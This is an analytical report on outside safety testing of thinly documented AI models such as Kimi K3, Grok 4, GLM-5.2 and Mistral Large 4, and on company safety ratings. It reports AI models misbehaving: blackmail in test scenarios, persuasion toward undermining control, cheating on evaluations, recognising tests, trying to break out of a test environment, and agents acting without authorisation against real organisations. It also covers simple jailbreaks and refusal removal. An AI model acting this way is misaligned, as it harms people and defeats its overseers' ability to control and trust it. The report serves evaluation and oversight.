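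The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with external filters switched off, although the public gets those models with the filters on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of the tests, so it might be more useful to a criminal without special access even though it is less capable. Once a model's weights are public, users can also remove its refusals with further training, so its behaviour on release day is a poor guide to how it will behave after others modify it.

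UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were out. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot has since released the weights and a technical report. UK AISI's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, still showed no such follow-up in late November 2026.

### How hosting and settings change the results

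The government test covered what Kimi K3 could do in cybersecurity, while *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) looked mainly at how the model behaves. Ajay Agarwal, of Anzen Research, ran the model on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. He also ran the official weights on another company's service, with reasoning off and no filter.

| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot's service, reasoning on, filter active | Other host, reasoning off, no filter |
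|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in an invented office scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grader |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Attempts to persuade users in favour of undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

The blackmail test had 100 runs in each set-up, and the gap is too large to be chance. It is large enough to change how Kimi K3 compares with other models. OpenAI's older GPT-4o blackmailed in 13% of runs, so Kimi K3 looks safer than GPT-4o in the first set-up and more dangerous in the second. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did it in 98% of runs.)

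A simpler explanation for the refusal figures is that Moonshot's filter blocked most of the harmless requests, which came back with empty answers. A tester who used only Moonshot's service might have wrongly concluded that the model itself was far too cautious.

For the other measures, the cause is unclear because Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning setting together. He links the drop in honesty to the reasoning setting, but his design can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Running the model on the second host with reasoning switched on would help. If the honesty score returned to about 0.94, the reasoning setting would be the likely cause, but if it stayed near 0.5, the likely cause would be the filter or the host.

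The first column is more relevant to a company that buys Moonshot's service, and the second to someone worried about what strangers will do with the weights. Neither set-up used tools or long conversations, so the results are weak evidence of how Kimi K3 behaves as an agent.

Agarwal also read 100 transcripts himself. In every one, the model stated that it was being tested, and in 42 it named the published test. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on well-known public tests. However, recognising the test didn't reliably make Kimi K3 behave well. In the second set-up, it recognised the blackmail test in 91% of runs and still blackmailed in about a quarter.

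Agarwal published most of his logs, so others can check much of this work. The exceptions include Kimi K3's answers to individual questions on two knowledge tests, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. He had asked Moonshot for a response but had not received one when he published.

### What success and failure show

Even a quick, informal test can be informative if the model fails badly enough. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes one person's tests on July 10 and 11, 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4. The tester asked for dangerous help in several areas, including chemical weapons, illegal drugs and suicide. Grok 4 gave detailed answers to simple requests, without any elaborate jailbreak. In some cases, it answered after its visible reasoning had identified the request as dangerous or illegal.

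This is very weak as a measurement. There was one tester, no comparison model and no count of attempts, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it. The post also doesn't report any check on whether the instructions would have worked. But it is good evidence that simple requests could get past the safeguards on Grok 4's public service that week, and it would be even if the service had refused a hundred other requests.

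The tester also inferred that xAI had done little meaningful red-teaming before the release. The evidence can't show this, because xAI might have found the same failures and released the model anyway. A few days later, the tester noticed new filters that blocked some requests by keyword but did not stop the methods in the post.

One reader objected that the risk of AI causing human extinction depends on how capable a model is and has almost nothing to do with refusals. Someone later pointed out in reply that xAI's own case for Grok 4's safety relied on safeguards. The reader may be right about extinction, but the test gave good reason to doubt that those safeguards worked.

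Success is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can do than failure is. If a model completes a task, it can do that task, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or deliberately held back, or the tester may have used poor prompts or stopped too early. Even with a perfect set-up, chance can hide an ability. If Kimi K3's true rate of completing The Last Ones is 10%, all ten attempts would fail 35% of the time, and the agencies would then have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

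Stopping a test too early now underestimates a model's abilities more than it used to. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests in which models attempted the same tasks with larger and larger token budgets. About 8% of the tasks in the main set of cyber exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes to about four hours, measured by how long the task takes a person.

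UK AISI recommends reporting scores at several token budgets. If the score has levelled off, a larger budget probably won't help much, though a better method still might. If the score was still rising when the test ended, the last score is only a lower bound. More tokens help most when the model can check its own work, for example by running a program. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

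The tests of GLM-5.2 show why failures need careful interpretation. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved nothing in a suite of long attack scenarios, although it often completed the early stages. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it also stalled partway through The Last Ones, but was about as good on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These results suggest that GLM-5.2 had trouble with long sequences of work. But UK AISI says it can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem. UK AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it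 made no special effort to improve their performance.

Successes need checking too. UK AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by finding the answer key has shown some ability, but not the one the test was meant to measure. A success can also mislead if the model learned the answers in training or an automated grader accepted a wrong answer. Testers should read the record of a surprising success before announcing it.

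### What outsiders cannot see

A good outside test can show what a released model does, but the developer keeps much of the evidence about how it prepared the model. Outsiders normally can't use earlier versions, including those without refusal training. With a closed model, they often can't tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. They also can't check how well the developer monitors accounts and removes people who misuse the service without risking the loss of an account.

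Outside testers don't know what was in the training data, so they may not know whether the model was trained on their test. They can't see the results the developer already had, how long its staff had to consider them, who decided to release the model, or whether anyone objected. An outside test after release also doesn't show whether the developer tested the model beforehand, so if UK AISI finds a model harmless, the developer may have established that carefully or may have been lucky.

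Open-weight models are easier to study in some respects because testers can keep an exact copy, run it without filters and repeat each other's work on the same version.

Outside evaluators who work with a developer before release can see more, as SecureBio did when OpenAI gave it versions of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, but they lose some independence. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers, and its usage limits rule out large tests. Someone who tests the public version after release doesn't need anyone's permission to publish and has no set deadline, but the model might cause harm before the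 testing is done.

### Cost and speed

That time matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw. The published tests have varied widely in speed.

| Test | Model available | Tested or published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal test of Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Tested July 10 and 11, 2025 | 1 to 2 days |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | Published December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
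| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | Dated July 8, 2026 | 22 days |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Published July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
| Agarwal on Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Published August 10, 2026 | 25 days |

Of the four tests of open-weight models, only the joint test of Kimi K3 was published before the weights were released. This was possible because Moonshot first offered the model through its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, releasing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Such a gap gives testers a chance to find a serious problem while the developer can still act on it.

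Running existing tests can be fairly cheap. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The cost rises quickly with better elicitation. UK AISI's comparison used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most 875 million tokens per model. At the average per-token price of an Opus attempt at The Last Ones, that comes to about $740. A limit of 50 million tokens per attempt would raise the maximum to about $15,000. The actual cost would be lower because many attempts finish early, but a small team would still have to choose between testing more models and testing each one properly.

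New tests can cost much more than old ones. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a cyber test using unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive told Axios that each vulnerability costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Outside testing also carries risks. Agarwal used OpenAI's models for comparison and grading, and OpenAI revoked his access key for prohibited biological use after he sent biology test questions through its service. He found no sign that this had affected his results. Cyber tests need secure isolation. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Since this happened at a government institute, a small group with a rented server has reason to be very careful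 about which tests it runs.

Parv Mahajan and his colleagues accidentally spent $6,000 running GPT-5.2 Pro on LAB-Bench, as Mahajan and a co-author admit in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. Claude Opus 4.6, which they were using to help run the tests, had selected the much more expensive Pro version. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published the evaluation they had been preparing, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, in April 2026.

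Mahajan and the co-author proposed a more deliberate version of this work. One to three people at an existing organisation would prepare a set of tests, ready to start as soon as a model came out. They would test every major release that lacked a substantive system card, and publish a report on the model's potential for catastrophic misuse and any signs that it was deceptive or otherwise misaligned. The team could begin with four existing tools: two biology tests, a cyber test and Petri, a tool for probing a model's behaviour. A more ambitious version would create new tests and examine the model's internal workings for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Mahajan and the co-author named cost as the main obstacle, but thought funders would be interested.

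The proposal is realistic in its basic form, since Agarwal produced an audit covering seven areas two weeks after Kimi K3's weights were due. A rapid team should improve on his audit by changing one setting at a time and publishing every answer it can safely release. It would be good at finding alarming abilities and obvious gaps in safeguards, but much worse at showing that a model is safe, because standard tests at modest budgets can easily miss an ability and models may recognise the best-known tests.

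No team appears to have taken on the whole job yet. UK AISI and CAISI come closest, with far more staff and access than the proposal envisages, but they concentrate on models at or near the frontier. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. SaferAI, Irregular and Agarwal have each tested particular models. None of these testers has publicly promised to test every major model released without a safety report, so whether an undocumented model gets an outside test depends on whether someone takes an interest in it.

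## Assessing a developer that has published nothing

Customers, officials and researchers often have to judge an undocumented model before anyone outside the company has tested it. There seems to be no standard procedure for this, so the procedure below combines existing methods. It borrows most from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute's staff apply the same search rules to every company, prefer a company's own documents to press reports, and send each company a questionnaire to fill the gaps.

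### A procedure in eight steps

1. **Identify the model.** Record its exact name and version, the date when people outside the company could first use it, and any later changes.
2. **Search for documents.** Check the launch announcement, model card, download page, technical papers and safety pages, in the developer's own language as well as in English. Save a dated copy of each page, including those with nothing relevant on them.
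3. **Classify the absence.** Decide which of the five kinds of absence applies, from a late report to no public sign of testing.
4. **Establish the duties.** List the pledges and laws that cover the release.
5. **Ask the developer.** Ask separately whether it ran tests and whether it will publish them, and give a date for the reply.
6. **Collect outside evaluations.** Note which version each evaluator tested and who paid.
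7. **Compare capabilities.** Find models that perform similarly and have safety documentation. If their developers or outside testers found a serious risk, check for the same risk here.
8. **State a graded conclusion.** Give a level of confidence for each claim, and say what evidence would change it.

If the assessor records where and when they looked, someone else can repeat the search. Saved copies of the developer's pages also show whether the developer later edits them, as xAI did with its model card for Grok 4.

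### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. The release is a useful test of the procedure because Mistral published some safety information that readers have to piece together.

Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) lists a public preview of "mistral-large-4" on October 6. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released the weights on October 29 after three more weeks of training. Mistral gives scores of 28% for the preview and 41% for the final version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a command-line terminal, so safety results for the preview don't automatically apply to the released weights. Selected partners had a third version, with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější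 model s otevřenými váhami*.

In its announcement of the weights, Mistral reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the cyber-related prompts in three public benchmarks. This was the highest rate it measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 51%. A Russian news article, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), omits the word "cyber" and presents the 96.6% as the refusal rate for harmful requests in general. Someone who relied on that article might wrongly conclude that Mistral had also published results on biological weapons.

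Mistral's chart caption lists the benchmarks but not the number of prompts. If there were 200 prompts, chance could shift the result by about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the lead over Kimi K3 might not be real.

Mistral also arranged for security companies, vetted partners and state institutions to red-team the less restricted version before releasing the weights. Accounts of the red-teaming date from early October, when it was still going on, so they couldn't include the findings. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said the company had expected this and prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*.

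Hugging Face also hosts a model card, which news.at's *Mistral Large 4* uses for details of the licence and architecture. An assessor should read the whole card and look for a technical report before concluding that the red-teaming results are unpublished.

Mistral Large 4 is at least partly documented, because the announcement reports a safety test and its result. The red-teaming provisionally counts as testing that was claimed but not published. This classification would be wrong if the model card includes the findings.

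**The duties.** Mistral's documents don't show whether the model has "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, news.at reports. Outsiders can make a rough estimate. Computertrends says Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, which is around 40% of its peak speed, the time needed to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would be

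10^25 / (3,800 × 10^15) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days

Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about ten months. Mistral could therefore easily have passed the EU threshold, but is less likely to have passed California's. If it did pass the EU threshold, it must give the AI Office a full report because it signed the Code of Practice. It may not have to publish even a summary.

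Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, under which it should have published a safety framework by February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full one. Unless Mistral has done so since, critics have a stronger case about the framework than about this model's documentation.

The institute sent its questionnaire to Mistral in April 2026 and got no response. Mistral might be more likely to answer a few narrow questions. Did the red-teamers test the final weights or only an earlier version? Did anyone test whether the model helps with biological weapons? Has Mistral sent a report to the AI Office, and will it publish any of that report?

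**Outside evaluations and capability.** Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, tested the preview and measured 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This is close to Mistral's own figure of 28%, which is slight evidence that the company's other numbers are accurate. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the results on three cybersecurity tests and on the Cyber Index, which matches their simple average. These tests measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards resist attack.

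| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (declined some tasks) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (declined some tasks) | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

Mistral's model ranks second of these four on the index. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost nothing on CyberGym because they refused to do the work. Without that test, Mistral's model has the lowest average at 33.5%, behind Astra at 50%, Opus at 42.5% and Luna at 40.5%. An assessor who compared only the index scores would mistake refusal for inability and overrate Mistral's model.

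Kimi K3 is a more useful comparison because British and American government agencies have tested it. They found that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. According to Mistral, Kimi K3 scored 41 on the Cyber Index and the final version of Mistral Large 4 scored 51, so Mistral's model may well be able to do the same. The scores don't establish this, because the index measures finding, reproducing and patching vulnerabilities rather than carrying out a long attack, but they are a good reason to run the agencies' test on Mistral's model. There is no similar comparison for biology, so that risk remains unknown.

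**The conclusion.**

| Claim | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral tested how the model responds to malicious cyber requests | High, since it published results for the preview and the final version | Evidence that the results are wrong |
| Outsiders red-teamed a less restricted version | Moderate, since the claim comes from Mistral | A statement from someone who took part |
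| The model could help with real cyberattacks | Fairly high, since news.at reports that Mistral concedes it could | Failure in realistic attack tests despite strong elicitation |
| The safeguards would stop a determined attacker | Low for downloaded copies, which users can retrain | Tests in which experts tried to retrain the model and failed |
| Mistral tested for help with biological weapons | Unknown | A section in the model card, or a reply from Mistral |
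| Mistral broke a legal duty to report | Not established | The AI Office's classification of the model and its record of what Mistral filed |

### What a buyer, a regulator and a researcher would do

A bank that wants to search its own software for weaknesses could reasonably buy Mistral Large 4 on this evidence. Its staff aren't trying to build weapons, so the uncertainty about biology hardly affects the decision. It may also benefit from a model that refuses less. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports Mistral co-founder Guillaume Lample as saying that customers sometimes can't get the access to closed models they need to defend themselves. The bank's main worries are mistakes and prompt injection, and it can test for both on its own code.

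The bank also has to decide where to run the model. Mistral monitors use and blocks malicious requests on its own service. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports Mistral's warning that these protections don't automatically carry over to a copy on the customer's servers, so the bank would have to provide its own.

A company building a public chatbot should ask for more, because strangers will use the model and some will try to misuse it. It could make the purchase conditional on seeing the red-teaming results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It can ask for them when it arranges its licence, since anyone who offers the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

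A regulator has to consider everyone the model could harm, including people who never chose to use it. It may also have legal powers that make much of the investigation unnecessary. The AI Office can ask Mistral for the technical documentation instead of estimating the computing power from a chip count. But regulators have less time, and one that wanted more tests before the weights were released had 23 days from the start of the preview. Stock told Journal du Net that cutting off access is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. He meant this as an advantage for customers, but it also means that no regulator can withdraw the model.

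A safety researcher would start with the risks that are both unknown and potentially serious, which here are biology and tampering. The researcher can use the weights to retrain a copy to stop refusing, then repeat the three refusal benchmarks. If a day's work cut the refusal rate from 97% to 10%, the published figure would be almost useless for judging the risk from attackers. The researcher could also test the retrained copy on the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed. The bank started from the same findings but has no reason to do any of this.

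### How the AI Safety Index works

Few people have time to go through eight steps for every company, so many rely on published ratings. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or experts on AI governance, gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged each company's grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

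| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D | No |
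| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | No |

The risk assessment grade relates most closely to safety documentation. It covers what companies have done for their current flagship models, not what they have promised. Its six indicators are dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

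In its summary, the institute explains xAI's D- quite clearly. It says xAI's evaluations have "gaping holes", with no data on AI research, and that no procedure connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision. It explains the four companies' F grades less well. It mainly tells those companies to publish safety frameworks, which the index grades separately, and it even credits Alibaba with disclosing more about misaligned behaviour than its peers. Readers who want the evidence behind an F have to look in the grading sheets in the appendix.

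An F can be worth more than zero. Mistral's overall score was 0.33, but it would have been about 0.12 if all five of its Fs were zeros and its D- in information sharing were worth the usual 0.7. At least some reviewers must therefore have given it some credit in areas where its average was still an F.

### Whether a blank should score zero

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies out of 100 based on how many specific facts they have disclosed about their flagship model and how they built it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

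Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* shows how this works for a single company. Mistral scored zero on a question asking for the five largest public datasets that went into the model, because it disclosed nothing about them. CRFM also prints an example answer, in which a fictional developer names the only two public sources it used. Mistral scored zero again on a question asking for the name of its web crawler and how websites can opt out, because it had described a crawler that fetches pages when a user asks for them, but not one that collects training data.

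Zero is the right score for a blank in an index that measures disclosure. In a safety rating, scoring a blank as zero amounts to assuming the worst about whatever the company left out. Whether blanks are scored as zero or excluded can change the ranking. Suppose two companies are rated on six indicators, each worth up to four points. Company A publishes results worth 4, 3 and 2 on three of them and nothing on the rest, while Company B publishes results worth 2 on all six. If blanks count as zero, B leads by 12 points to 9. If they are excluded, A leads with an average of 3 to B's 2.

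| Treatment of blanks | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Leave them out of the average | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Show the lowest and highest possible average | 1.5 to 3.5 | 2.0 |

Leaving blanks out is the worst option, since Company A could raise its score further by withholding its two weaker results. Counting blanks as zero removes that incentive, because publishing a bad result can then never lower a score. But it gives a company that ran careful tests and reported them only to a regulator the same score as a company that ran none. Giving a range is the most accurate of the three options, though a newspaper can't easily turn ranges into a league table. A rater could get most of the benefit of a range by printing beside each score the number of indicators that had any public evidence.

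### Openness and safety

The Stanford index sets out to measure transparency, so a company could score 100 by fully disclosing that its model is dangerous. The AI Safety Index tries to measure safety, but it relies mainly on public information, which the Future of Life Institute says makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

In its table, the grade for current harms depends less on what a company publishes than the grade for risk assessment does, because it draws partly on benchmarks that outsiders run on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Their models do tolerably on outside tests, so poor documentation may account for much of the gap. Mistral got an F in both, and the institute criticises its weak results on safety benchmarks, so secrecy isn't the only reason it came last. The comparison is rough, because the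 current harms grade also covers privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.

Some indicators don't measure openness or safety very directly. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A company could oppose the ban and still test its models thoroughly. Another indicator covers lobbying on safety regulation, on which the reviewers may have strong views. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest but accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

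Ratings of documentation can also disagree. xAI was among the top companies in the automated survey by Mamirov and colleagues in late 2025, but it came joint last in the Stanford index that December. The survey weighted safety topics heavily, while the Stanford index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the model. Neither result shows whether xAI's models were safe.

### How much the company survey matters

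The five companies that answered the institute's 35-question survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But answering the survey may not have caused the higher ranks, because companies that cooperate with raters probably also publish more and may take more care.

Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, but if they weighted them equally, returning the survey would add at most 0.07 points to a developer's overall score. That is too little to explain the gap between OpenAI and Mistral. But it is several times the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which didn't, so the order of those two isn't meaningful.

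The answers can also affect other grades. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies, which a company may never have published, and six were about outside testing before release. But answering didn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai got an F for governance, the area that includes whistleblowing, while Alibaba got a D-. For risk assessment, Z.ai got an F and xAI, which didn't answer, got a D-. xAI had returned the survey for earlier editions, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F this time, but the reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

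The institute defends the survey as a way for companies to fill gaps in the public record. It highlights survey answers in the grading sheets so readers can see which evidence came from the survey. It also gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western habits of publication. However, the institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

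Ratings also go out of date quickly. xAI released Grok 4.6 two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and Mistral Large 4 came out two months later. Mistral's F for risk assessment therefore doesn't cover the new model, though it is a reason to look closely at how Mistral tested it.
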